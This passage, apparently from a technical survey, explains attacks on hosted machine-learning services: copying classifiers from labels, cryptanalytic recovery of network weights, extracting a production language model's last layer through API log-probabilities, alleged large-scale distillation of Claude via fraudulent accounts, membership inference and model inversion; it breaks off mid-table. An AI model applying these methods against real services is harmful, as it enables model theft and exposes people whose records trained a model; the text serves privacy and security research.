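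The classifier from the worked example labels (0, 0) positive and (0, 1) negative, so its boundary crosses the segment between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the crossing at (0, 0.5) to within a thousandth. A second search, from (1, 0) to (1, 4), takes 12 queries and finds a crossing at (1, 2.5). The boundary must be the line through these two points, x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5.

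The attacker has now used more than 20 queries instead of three and still does not know the parameters, because infinitely many choices give the same boundary, including weights of (4, −2) with a constant of 1. The copy will give the same labels as the original, but nobody can work out the original's confidence scores from labels alone.

Tramèr and colleagues compared Lowd and Meek's method with a more general approach, in which the attacker trains a new model on the returned labels. They tried three ways of choosing the inputs. The simplest was to pick them at random, and another was to use line searches to find points near the original's decision boundary. In the third, adaptive retraining, the attacker trained a rough copy, queried the original on inputs that the copy classified with low confidence, and retrained the copy with the new labels, repeating this over several rounds.

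Adaptive retraining was the best of the three for logistic regression. With two classes, it needed 827 queries on average to reach more than 99% agreement. Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050, but it was the most efficient once the attacker had enough queries for a line search on every input.

| Model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (100% agreement) | 827 (over 99%) |
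| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.16%) |

Removing the scores made copying 20 to 100 times more expensive in these tests, but the original cost was tiny. Copying the digit classifier from labels alone took 65,000 queries. At Amazon's 2016 price and speed, this would have cost $6.50 and taken less than two hours, compared with seven cents and 70 seconds with scores. These figures are estimates, because Tramèr and colleagues ran the label-only tests on their own models and left it to others to try them on commercial services.

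For neural networks, however, the researchers doubted that copying would save an attacker money over paying for predictions, and choosing inputs cleverly hardly improved on choosing them at random. Their networks were also very small. Papernot and colleagues failed when they used random inputs to copy a classifier of 784-pixel digits. The digits here had only 64 pixels, which may explain much of the difference, since random points cover a small space far better than a large one.

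### Accuracy and fidelity

"Agreement" in these results means that the copy gives the same label as the original, whether or not that label is correct. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues built their 2020 paper *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* around the difference between this kind of agreement, which they call fidelity, and accuracy, which is how often the copy is right.

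A copy's accuracy can differ from its fidelity, which is the share of inputs it labels the same way as the original. Suppose the original labels 920 of 1,000 images correctly. A perfect copy also has an accuracy of 92%, and its fidelity is 100%. Another copy corrects 60 of the original's 80 errors, repeats the other 20, and makes 30 new ones. It labels 950 images correctly, so its accuracy is 95%, but it matches the original on only 910, so its fidelity is 91%.

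An attacker who wants to avoid prediction fees would prefer a copy that gives correct answers, even where the original is wrong. Finding out which loan applications a bank's classifier wrongly approves requires a copy that reproduces the classifier's mistakes. Attackers who only want a substitute model for crafting adversarial examples can manage with a copy that matches the original much less closely.

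Fidelity also depends on which inputs the attacker tests. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on real data and on random points from the whole input space. When they copied multiclass logistic regressions from labels alone, agreement was higher on the real data. They suggest that real examples tend to lie far from the decision boundary, where even a rough copy agrees with the original. A copy with 99% fidelity on ordinary data may therefore be much less faithful near the boundary, where adversarial examples lie.

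The strictest standard is functional equivalence, which requires the copy to compute the same output as the original for every possible input. Their parameters may differ. In many networks, each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Doubling such a neuron's constant and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer, as long as each keeps its connections.

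### Recovering a neural network from labels

Cryptographers have worked on functional equivalence for years, treating the network's parameters as a secret key and its answers as clues to the key. Until 2024 their attacks needed the network's raw outputs, the numbers it computes before turning them into probabilities. Several of these researchers had written that returning only labels was a defence.

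Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that withholding scores does not fully prevent copying. "Hard label" is the cryptographers' term for a label returned without scores. Because the overall scale of the outputs cannot be recovered from labels, the researchers count a copy as successful if its outputs are all the same positive multiple of the original's.

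Their attack relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear in patches. For any given input, some neurons are active, meaning that their weighted sum is positive, and the others pass on zero. As long as the same neurons stay active, the output follows a simple formula:

f(x) = Γ · x + B

Here Γ is a list of weights and B is a constant. Both depend on the network's parameters and on which neurons are active. The decision boundary is where f(x) = 0, so it consists of flat pieces that meet at bends where a neuron switches on or off.

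A tiny network with two inputs shows what the pieces reveal:

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1

The boundary is the line x₁ = 1 when only the first neuron is active, x₂ = 1 when only the second is active, and x₁ + x₂ = 1 when both are. The first two lines show which input each neuron responds to, and the third shows how much each neuron counts relative to the other. An attacker can find all three with line searches, using only the labels.

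Chen and colleagues prove that the general case is similar. In a network with n neurons, n + 1 particular combinations of active neurons contain all the information about the parameters. The attack searches for points on the boundary, works out the formula for each flat piece, and combines the formulas to recover the network.

The researchers tested the attack on networks with random parameters and on classifiers they had trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The largest networks had about 100,000 parameters, and the attack took no more than several hours on a single processor core.

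The parameter count makes these networks sound larger than they need to be. If each of four neurons reads 25,000 numbers, the network already has 100,000 weights. The number of neurons is what limits the attack, because the number of queries grows roughly as

d × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of inputs and ε is the precision the attacker wants. Each extra neuron doubles the number of queries, and ten extra neurons multiply it by about 1,000. The computing time grows faster still, with a factor of 2 to the power n².

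Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. They describe their attack's running time as polynomial, meaning that it grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each neuron. They presented the attack at the Eurocrypt 2025 conference.

A few months later, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found an exception. Some neurons are active for practically every input, so an attacker almost never sees them switch. A single such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it makes the copy noticeably wrong. The chance of seeing it switch falls exponentially as the network gets deeper, so waiting is not a good solution. Ito and colleagues propose a workaround that uses information from later layers,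 but their result means that the polynomial claim does not hold for every network.

These attacks are still far from copying a typical commercial image classifier. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, which providers of automated training usually keep secret. The network they attack has a single output, so it distinguishes only two classes, and all its neurons use the ReLU activation function. Commercial image classifiers often distinguish hundreds of classes and have millions of parameters.

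The attacker must also be able to submit any real number as an input, and the network must calculate with 64-bit precision. An image API usually accepts only 256 brightness levels per pixel, so a line search that changes one pixel from black to white runs out of finer shades after eight steps.

Researchers are now removing some of these assumptions. Two papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, deal with networks whose architecture the attacker does not know. The second is about convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Two other recent papers, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), develop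 the label-only attack further. A provider would be unwise to count on the present limits lasting.

For now, a company that wants to copy an image classifier would do better to train its own network on the labels the classifier returns. The copy would not be exact, but it could be accurate enough to use.

### Language models

Language models are much larger than the networks in these experiments, but researchers have recovered part of one exactly. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted the last layer of production language models from the log-probabilities that an API returned. (A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token.)

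The attack works because the last layer turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one. Suppose the model computes 2,000 internal numbers and the last layer converts them into scores for 50,000 tokens. Every list of 50,000 scores is then a weighted sum of the same 2,000 basic lists. If an attacker collects the scores for a few thousand different prompts, each new list will eventually be a weighted sum of those already collected. This starts after 2,000 lists, which reveals how many internal numbers the model computes. Those lists also determine the last layer, apart from a choice of coordinates.

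The APIs showed log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token they chose. The team used this option to move other tokens into the visible group and obtain their log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards. The attack did not recover any of the earlier layers, which perform most of the model's computation.

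A company can acquire a language model's abilities without its parameters by training another model on its replies, which is called distillation. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 13 million exchanges from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and about 150,000 from DeepSeek.

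That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a single customer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had used resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of other customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made much larger claims in September. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba using just over 3,500 accounts, or about 43,000 exchanges per account. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven accused laboratories and puts Moonshot's total for the same months at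 more than 23 million exchanges.

The U.S. security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Five are also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth is StepFun.

The exact figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The company identified the laboratories from IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also has an interest in the matter, since it used the February announcement to argue for American export controls on advanced chips.

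Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations are an attempt to hold China back. SenseTime was one of the laboratories Anthropic accused in September. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that American AI companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. Those accusations may affect how much sympathy the companies deserve, but they are not evidence about whether the distillation campaigns took place.

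It is also unclear how much the laboratories gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the improvement "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not give a precise figure.

Like the retraining attack of 2016, copying a language model from its generated text means training a new model on the old one's answers. But a language model's reply can contain a complete worked solution, which carries much more information than a classifier's label. Anthropic said that several of the laboratories had tried to obtain Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone.

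A copy is also harder to define for a language model than for a classifier. Anyone with access to two image classifiers can measure fidelity by checking how often their labels match, but two language models can give equally good replies with hardly a word in common. The laboratories already had models of their own and, by Anthropic's account, wanted particular skills such as programming and the use of software tools. A distilled model may therefore acquire valuable abilities from the original but still behave quite differently in other ways, including in what it refuses to do.

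The distinction largely disappears when a customer uses a language model as a classifier. If the application returns only a class name, an attacker can collect those names and train a small classifier on them without reproducing the model's other abilities.

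## Learning about the training data from the answers

A classifier's answers can also reveal whose records went into its training. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's hospital data, and wants to know whether the classifier was trained on it. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a classifier only on cancer patients, anyone whose record was in the training data has had cancer.

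Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tried it on classifiers they had trained with Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Prediction API. It worked very well on some classifiers and not at all on others.

### Shadow models

Classifiers tend to be more confident about their training examples than about new ones. A high score alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, though, because some inputs are easy to classify. The attacker needs to know what scores to expect for records inside and outside the training data, and can find out by training shadow models. These imitate the hosted classifier but are trained on data the attacker has chosen.

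The attacker collects records similar to the ones the customer probably used and uploads some of them to the same cloud service, which trains a shadow model on them, presumably by the same hidden method it used for the customer. The attacker then queries the shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of other records, and labels each set of scores "in" or "out". After repeating this with several shadow models, the attacker trains a classifier, called the attack model, to tell the two kinds of scores apart. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each class because the scores depend heavily on the class. To test a record, the attacker sends it to the hosted classifier and passes the scores to the attack model.

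The researchers' main test used the shopping histories of 197,324 people. Each record shows which of 600 products a person bought, and the classifier sorts shoppers into 100 shopping styles. The researchers trained each hosted classifier on 10,000 records and built 20 shadow models from the rest. They measured the attack's precision, which is the share of records it labeled as members of the training data that really were members. Half of the test records were members, so random guessing would have a precision of about 50%. The attack's median precision across the 100 classes was 94% for Google's classifier and 74% for Amazon's in its default configuration. The attack also found almost all the members.

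An attacker who has no records similar to the training data can make some up. If the attacker knows how often people buy each product, they can draw each entry of a fake record at random to match those rates. Attacks using shadow models trained on such records had a precision of 79.5% against Google's classifier, compared with 93.5% when the shadow models were trained on real records.

The attacker can also start with a random record and keep changes that raise the classifier's score for a chosen class. This gave a precision of 89.6% but found only about half the members. It needed 156 queries per fake record, so the 30,000 records took about 4.7 million queries. These would have cost about $2,300 at Google's minimum price in 2016. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail for high-resolution images because there are far more possible inputs to explore.

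### The role of overfitting

A classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new data. The usual sign is a gap between its accuracy on the training data and its accuracy on other data. Shokri and colleagues measured both for the classifiers they trained with Google's service:

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
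|---|---|---|---|
| Income above or below $50,000 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Shopping styles, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping styles, 20 classes | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping styles, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital procedures, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The attack did no better than guessing against the income classifier, which was almost as accurate on new data as on its training data. Against the shopping classifier, the attack became more precise as the number of shopping styles rose, because the classifier had to learn finer details about fewer people in each class.

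The attack's results varied widely between hospital patients, which the average doesn't show. The records came from hospital stays in Texas, and the classifier predicted the patient's main procedure. The attack's precision was above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

How much a classifier leaks about its training data depends on the type of model as well as on overfitting. On the 100-class shopping task, Amazon's default classifier was 47 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Google's had a smaller gap of 34 points but leaked more. A customer who uploads too few examples to a current automated training service can still get an overfitted classifier.

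### Inferring membership from labels

A service can hide its scores and still leak membership. The simplest label-only attack sends the record once and calls it a member if the label is correct. Suppose half of the tested records are members. The attack is right about the members that the classifier labels correctly and about the non-members that it gets wrong, so its accuracy is

½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − accuracy on new data)

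The gap attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the classifier labels it correctly. When half the records tested are from the training data, the attack's accuracy depends only on the gap between the classifier's training and test accuracies, hence the name. Against Google's 100-class shopping classifier, the attack is 67% accurate. It cannot separate members from non-members when the classifier labels both correctly.

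More queries can make that distinction. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, measure how far an input is from the decision boundary, because training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples. For a two-class logistic regression, this distance contains the same information as the score:

distance = |ln(p/(1 − p))| / ‖w‖

If the weight vector has length ‖w‖ = 2.8, an input scored 0.90 is about 0.8 from the boundary, and one scored 0.99 is about 1.6 away. The formula does not hold for deep networks, but the researchers expected a similar relationship near the data.

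The attacker searches for the smallest change that alters the label and calls the record a member if that change is larger than some threshold. A shadow model shows where to set the threshold. A cruder version adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label survives. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used the boundary search for images and 10,000 noisy queries per record for tables:

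| Training data | Gap attack | Attack with scores | Attack with many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Shopping histories | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Incomes | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Labels revealed nearly as much as scores but cost far more to collect. On a set of photographs in ten classes, the boundary search needed about 2,500 queries per record to match an attack that uses one set of scores per record. At the $0.10 per 1,000 queries that Clarifai charged, checking 10,000 people would cost $2,500 with labels and $1 with scores. With fewer than 100 queries per record, the label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by four percentage points.

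These classifiers were easy to attack because the researchers trained them on small data sets, as earlier studies had done. Every attack became weaker as the training set grew.

However, a model can become more accurate on new data without leaking less about its training data. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues added slightly shifted copies of each photograph to the training data, their classifier's accuracy on new photographs rose from 49.7% to 58.7%. The boundary attack became less accurate, but an attack that queried shifted copies became more accurate, because the classifier had learned to recognise those copies too.

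Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently developed a similar boundary attack. On their most overfitted ten-class photograph classifier, changing the label required an average ℓ2 change of 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. With 131 queries per photograph, the attack reached an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member) of 0.82 on this classifier, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It stopped improving after about 2,500 queries per photograph.

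They also found a way to set the threshold without a shadow model or any similar data. The attacker makes about 100 images of random noise, which are certainly not in the training data, and measures how much each image must change before the model gives it a different label.

If the attacker does have similar data, Li and Zhang's other attack can test large numbers of people with far fewer queries. The attacker trains a copy on the hosted classifier's labels for this data. Records from the original training data tend to get better scores from the copy too, although the copy never trained on them. Once the copy exists, testing another person requires no more queries to the service. On the most overfitted ten-class classifier, the attack's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack.

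Average results also overstate the reliability of boundary searches. Xu (2023) points out in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* that the usual search starts from a random image and may end at a distant part of the boundary, so the same record can look like a member in one run and a non-member in another. The usual search missed the nearest boundary for more than half of Xu's samples, while a version that tried every other class found it for almost all of them.

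### Using explanations to save queries

Later attacks try to avoid making thousands of queries per record. According to Hamdache and colleagues, *OSLO* (2024) needs one query per record, but in its photograph experiments the attacker first trains several models on 25,000 other images. They also describe LoMime, a 2026 attack that copies the classifier and then tests people's records against the copy. LoMime's AUC on shopping histories was 0.87 after a million queries but about 0.57 after 10,000.

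If a service explains its decisions, *XposedMIA*, the attack by Hamdache and colleagues, uses the explanation to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. It needs only one request per person and requires neither a copy of the model nor shadow models. The attacker must first set the threshold using some records whose membership is already known. Someone who contributed training data would have such records, and someone with access to a leak might too.

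The researchers tested LIME and three methods that produce counterfactuals (changed records that get a different label). NICE builds the counterfactual from a similar record with another label, Wachter uses a mathematical optimisation, and Growing Spheres searches at random in widening circles. Half of the tested records were members:

| Attack | Shopping histories | Places visited | Hospital stays |
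|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack, no explanation | 69.2% | 66.1% | 65.2% |
| LIME | 85.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| NICE | 84.8% | 74.0% | 62.7% |
| Wachter | 92.1% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Growing Spheres | 95.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |

On the hospital data, attacks using LIME and NICE explanations did slightly worse than the gap attack, which ignores the explanation. On the income data, no counterfactual method did better than guessing.

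Sometimes the lack of an explanation was evidence of membership. On the hospital data, Growing Spheres failed to find a counterfactual for 21.6% of members but only 4.1% of non-members, probably because the members were farther from the boundary. A service that reports such failures gives an attacker additional evidence about which records were in the training data.

With DiVE, a method that generates counterfactual images, members had smaller distances than non-members, contrary to the assumption that members are farther away. The attack still classified 84% of records correctly on photographs in ten classes, because it learns from the known records whether members have larger or smaller distances.

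Hamdache and colleagues say that about 30 known records are enough to set the threshold, but their main results used 540 or 600. In a separate test with Wachter on shopping histories, 30 members and 30 non-members gave almost the same accuracy as the full set, so the attack does seem to need little data. A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested the attack only on their own classifiers. Amazon's Clarify, one of the commercial tools they mention, returns SHAP values, which measure each field's contribution to a decision. The attack does not work with these values because they contain no distance.

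### How often the attacker is right about a person

Almost all of these tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. In practice, members may be rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 are in the training data, and an attack flags 90% of members and 10% of non-members. It flags 90 members and 990 non-members, so only about 8% of the people it flags are members. This share, called the attack's precision, would be 90% on a balanced test.

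In general, if members make up a share m of the population, the precision is

m × TPR / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of members the attack identifies, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags as members. Even the strongest result against Google looks much weaker by this measure. About 5% of the shopping histories were in the training data. If the attack had the same error rates on the whole collection as in the test, it would flag about 9,900 members and 12,900 non-members, so most of the histories it flagged would be false positives.

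The objection is weaker when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone is in the training data. If half of a clinic's patients are in the data and the attacker knows someone was a patient there, the balanced test is realistic.

Average accuracy can also hide the fact that an attacker can identify a few people with near certainty. For example, two attacks could both be 60% accurate on a balanced test, with the first flagging 60% of members and 40% of non-members, and the second flagging only 20% of members but no non-members. In the population of 10,000, the first attack flags 4,020 people, of whom only 60 are members, which is almost useless. The second flags 20 people, all of them members.

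For this reason, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This means setting a threshold strict enough that the attack wrongly flags perhaps one non-member in 1,000, then counting how many members it still finds. Even that false-positive rate may be too high when members are very rare.

Xu reports that searching towards every class improves label-only attacks most on this measure. Hamdache and colleagues discuss Carlini's argument but report only overall accuracy and AUC. Their best result was 95% accuracy on shopping histories. If 1% of the population were members and the error rates stayed the same, about one in six of the attack's positive identifications would be correct. A stricter threshold might do much better, but their results do not show how many members it would find.

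Some people are also easier to identify than others. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that attackers could improve their precision by targeting unusual records, unless training included strong safeguards against memorising individuals. A classifier that resists attack on average may therefore still expose a patient with a rare combination of conditions.

### Recovering what the attacker does not know

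An attacker must already have a record to use membership inference, but can use model inversion to try to fill in missing information. Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart demonstrated two versions of model inversion in 2015, one on decision trees from BigML and the other on face recognition.

In the decision-tree version, the attacker knows most of a person's survey answers and wants to learn another. The attacker tries each possible answer and chooses the one that best fits the tree's prediction for that person, taking into account how common each answer is.

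In the face-recognition version, each class is a person. The attacker chooses a name and keeps adjusting an image to raise the classifier's score for that name. The final image need not match any photograph in the training data, but it can still seriously breach the person's privacy, because a typical image from a class that contains only one person will look like that person.

Model inversion reveals much less about classes that contain many different things. Shokri and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted photographs into ten classes, including birds, ships and trucks. The reconstructed images did not match any training photograph, and people could not recognise what they showed. The best one, for trucks, vaguely resembled an average of all the truck pictures.

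Model inversion can also work when the scores are hidden. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022), Mostafa Kahla and colleagues used a second network, trained on public photographs, to generate realistic faces. Their attack starts with a generated face that the classifier labels as the target person, tests variations of it, and moves away from those that get a different label. This leads towards faces that are more typical of the person. But much of the realistic detail comes from the generator, so a convincing picture may not be an accurate likeness.

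Guessing an unknown fact about a person from a model does not always expose the training data. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that learns a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone who knows about the link can guess that a person with the trait may have the disease, even if that person's record was not in the training data. Removing one person's record would therefore not protect them. Membership inference is a more specific test because it measures what a classifier reveals about people because it was trained on their records.

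### Agents that run the attacks

These attacks require some expertise, particularly in choosing data and settings for the shadow models. *AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents for this work, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps. A controller agent receives a short description of the service and decides which attacks are possible. It then starts a separate agent for each attack. Each of these agents chooses a data set and a type of network, runs a prepared program and writes a report for non-experts.

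The system can carry out membership inference, model extraction and the reconstruction of training images. It can also try to infer a personal attribute, such as gender, that the service was not meant to predict. Wu and colleagues tested it on 20 image classifiers and compared it with a human expert:

| Attack | Agents | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, accuracy | 82.2% | 83.2% |
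| Model extraction, accuracy of the copy | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| Attribute inference, accuracy | 72.4% | 74.8% |

The agents completed every attack in every run when using GPT-4o. An existing agent for general machine-learning experiments completed only 26.3% of the tasks with the same programs and data. An average run took 17 minutes and cost $0.63 in language-model fees.

The comparison with the expert is somewhat uneven. The expert knew how the researchers had trained the classifiers and had data from the same collections, but used a standard toolkit with default settings. The agents chose their own settings, which probably helps explain why their copies were more accurate.

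The agents also had easier targets than a typical attacker would. Wu and colleagues built all 20 services themselves, and every one returned a full set of probabilities. The 12 face classifiers also exposed numbers from their internal layers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the agents would do against a commercial service that returns only labels.

Wu and colleagues intend the system for providers, auditors and regulators, and plan to review each request for access. Shokri and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that platforms measure how much a model leaks before choosing it for a customer, and warn the customer about the risk. If agents can run the tests this cheaply, the cost of expert labour is no longer a good reason to skip them.

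## Fooling a hosted classifier by way of a substitute model

In the attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker trains a rough copy of a hosted classifier on the labels it returns, crafts adversarial examples on this substitute model, and sends them to the hosted classifier. The attack relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. The researchers tried it on digit classifiers they had trained using services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and told all three companies. In the main tests, each classifier mislabelled more than three quarters of the altered digits.

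### How the substitute learns

The attacker begins with a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit, and chooses a type of network that suits the task. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Query the hosted classifier with each new image and record its label.
2. Train the substitute, F, from scratch on all the labelled images.
3. Make one new image from each image in the collection, and go back to step 1.

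The new images come from this formula:

x′ = x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)])

J_F(x) is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the substitute's score for that class would rise if that pixel became brighter. Õ(x) is the label the hosted classifier gave x, and the attacker uses only that label's row. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and λ sets the step size, usually 0.1. If the hosted classifier labelled x a 3, pixels that would raise the substitute's score for 3 if brightened get brighter by 0.1, and those that would lower it get darker by 0.1. No pixel goes past pure black or pure white.

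The substitute's score for "3" should be higher on the new image than on the old one, so the next query tests what the substitute has learned. If the hosted classifier labels the new image "8", the substitute was relying on the wrong pixels, and the next round of training corrects it. Papernot and colleagues chose these directions because the substitute's output changes along them, and training requires more examples where the output changes.

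Earlier queries with random noise had failed, probably because noise does not resemble digits. The training data barely constrain the decision boundary that far from handwriting, so labels for noise provide little information about what separates a 3 from an 8. An image with 784 random pixels, spread evenly between black and white, is about 16 away in ℓ2 distance from a digit drawn in pure black and white. One step of the formula moves a digit by at most 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so the first queries it produces stay close to real digits.

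The collection doubles in every round, and the attacker needs one query to label each image, so ρ rounds starting from n images take n × 2^ρ queries. A hundred images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten.

To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, a standard way to pick a fixed number of items, κ, from a list of any length. The program keeps the first κ images and then works through the rest. The i-th image replaces a randomly chosen one of those kept with probability κ/i, which gives every image on the list the same chance of selection. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker makes new images only from the κ selected ones, and the total falls to

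n × 2^σ + κ × (ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

The researchers also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. After several steps in one direction, many pixels have reached black or white and can go no further. A negative step also lowers the substitute's score for the current label, which moves the image towards the substitute's decision boundary. When the researchers targeted a deep network on their own machine, the substitute matched the target's label on 78.01% of test digits after nine rounds with a constant sign. Reversing the sign raised this to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90% but used far fewer queries.

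Only the substitute needs a gradient. Deep substitutes trained with sign reversal agreed with a logistic regression on 89.16% of test digits and with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, on 85.67%. They agreed with a decision tree on only 61.10%, perhaps because a tree's output changes abruptly at thresholds.

### Crafting the examples

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker knows all its parameters and can craft adversarial examples without further queries. The main tests used the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

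x* = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓ c(F, x, y))

Here c is the cost function, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ c is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the cost, so ε is the ℓ∞ perturbation bound. For a two-class logistic regression, no other change within the bound raises the cost more. For a deep network, the method is an approximation because the gradient changes as the pixels change.

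The formula uses only the signs of the gradient, which helps explain why a rough copy can be good enough. In the invented two-class example from earlier, z was about 2.2 and the average weight was 0.1. Suppose that all 784 weights have exactly this size and that the substitute gives the right sign for a share a of them. Pixels with the right sign lower z and the others raise it, so z falls by

784 × 0.1 × ε × (2a − 1)

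The label changes once this exceeds 2.2. With ε = 0.05, the substitute must get 78% of the signs right. With ε = 0.3, 55% is enough, which is slightly better than chance. Real weights differ in size, and real pixel values can't go beyond black or white, but the example shows how much a large perturbation bound can compensate for a poor substitute.

Papernot and colleagues also tested a method that changes a few pixels a lot. It ranks pixels by how strongly they raise the score of a chosen wrong class while lowering the others. Changing 7.14% of the pixels fooled the target 14.70% of the time on average, and changing 28.57% fooled it 55.53% of the time. The two methods did about equally well for the same total amount of change.

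### MetaMind's deep network

The researchers attacked MetaMind's classifier twice. They started one attack with 150 images from the MNIST test set, which was not used to train the classifier, and the other with 100 digits they drew on a laptop's trackpad. They trained each substitute over six rounds, doubling its training set each time, then altered the MNIST test digits with ε = 0.3.

| Starting images | Substitute's accuracy before the first doubling | After six rounds | Altered digits that MetaMind mislabelled |
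|---|---|---|---|
| 150 from the MNIST test set | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 drawn by hand | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The hand-drawn run matters more because it used no MNIST images to train the substitute. That substitute got a third of ordinary digits wrong, but the examples it produced still fooled the hosted classifier almost four times in five.

Papernot and colleagues report 6,400 labelled samples (100 × 2⁶) in a passage that covers both runs, but this figure fits only the run that started from 100 hand-drawn digits. The more successful run started from 150 images, and doubling that number six times gives 9,600, so it probably took 50% more queries.

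MetaMind's classifier would have mislabelled about 5% of the digits without any attack. The attacker also had little control over which wrong label it returned. As ε increased, the classifier labelled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, and at ε = 0.25 it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. The attack would therefore be useful for making a filter fail, but not for making a cheque reader return a particular digit.

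### Amazon and Google

For the other two services, Papernot and colleagues started with 100 images from the test set and trained both deep networks and logistic regressions as substitutes. The table shows the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service mislabelled at ε = 0.3. The run with 2,000 queries used reservoir sampling and sign reversal.

| Queries | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic regression |
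|---|---|---|---|---|
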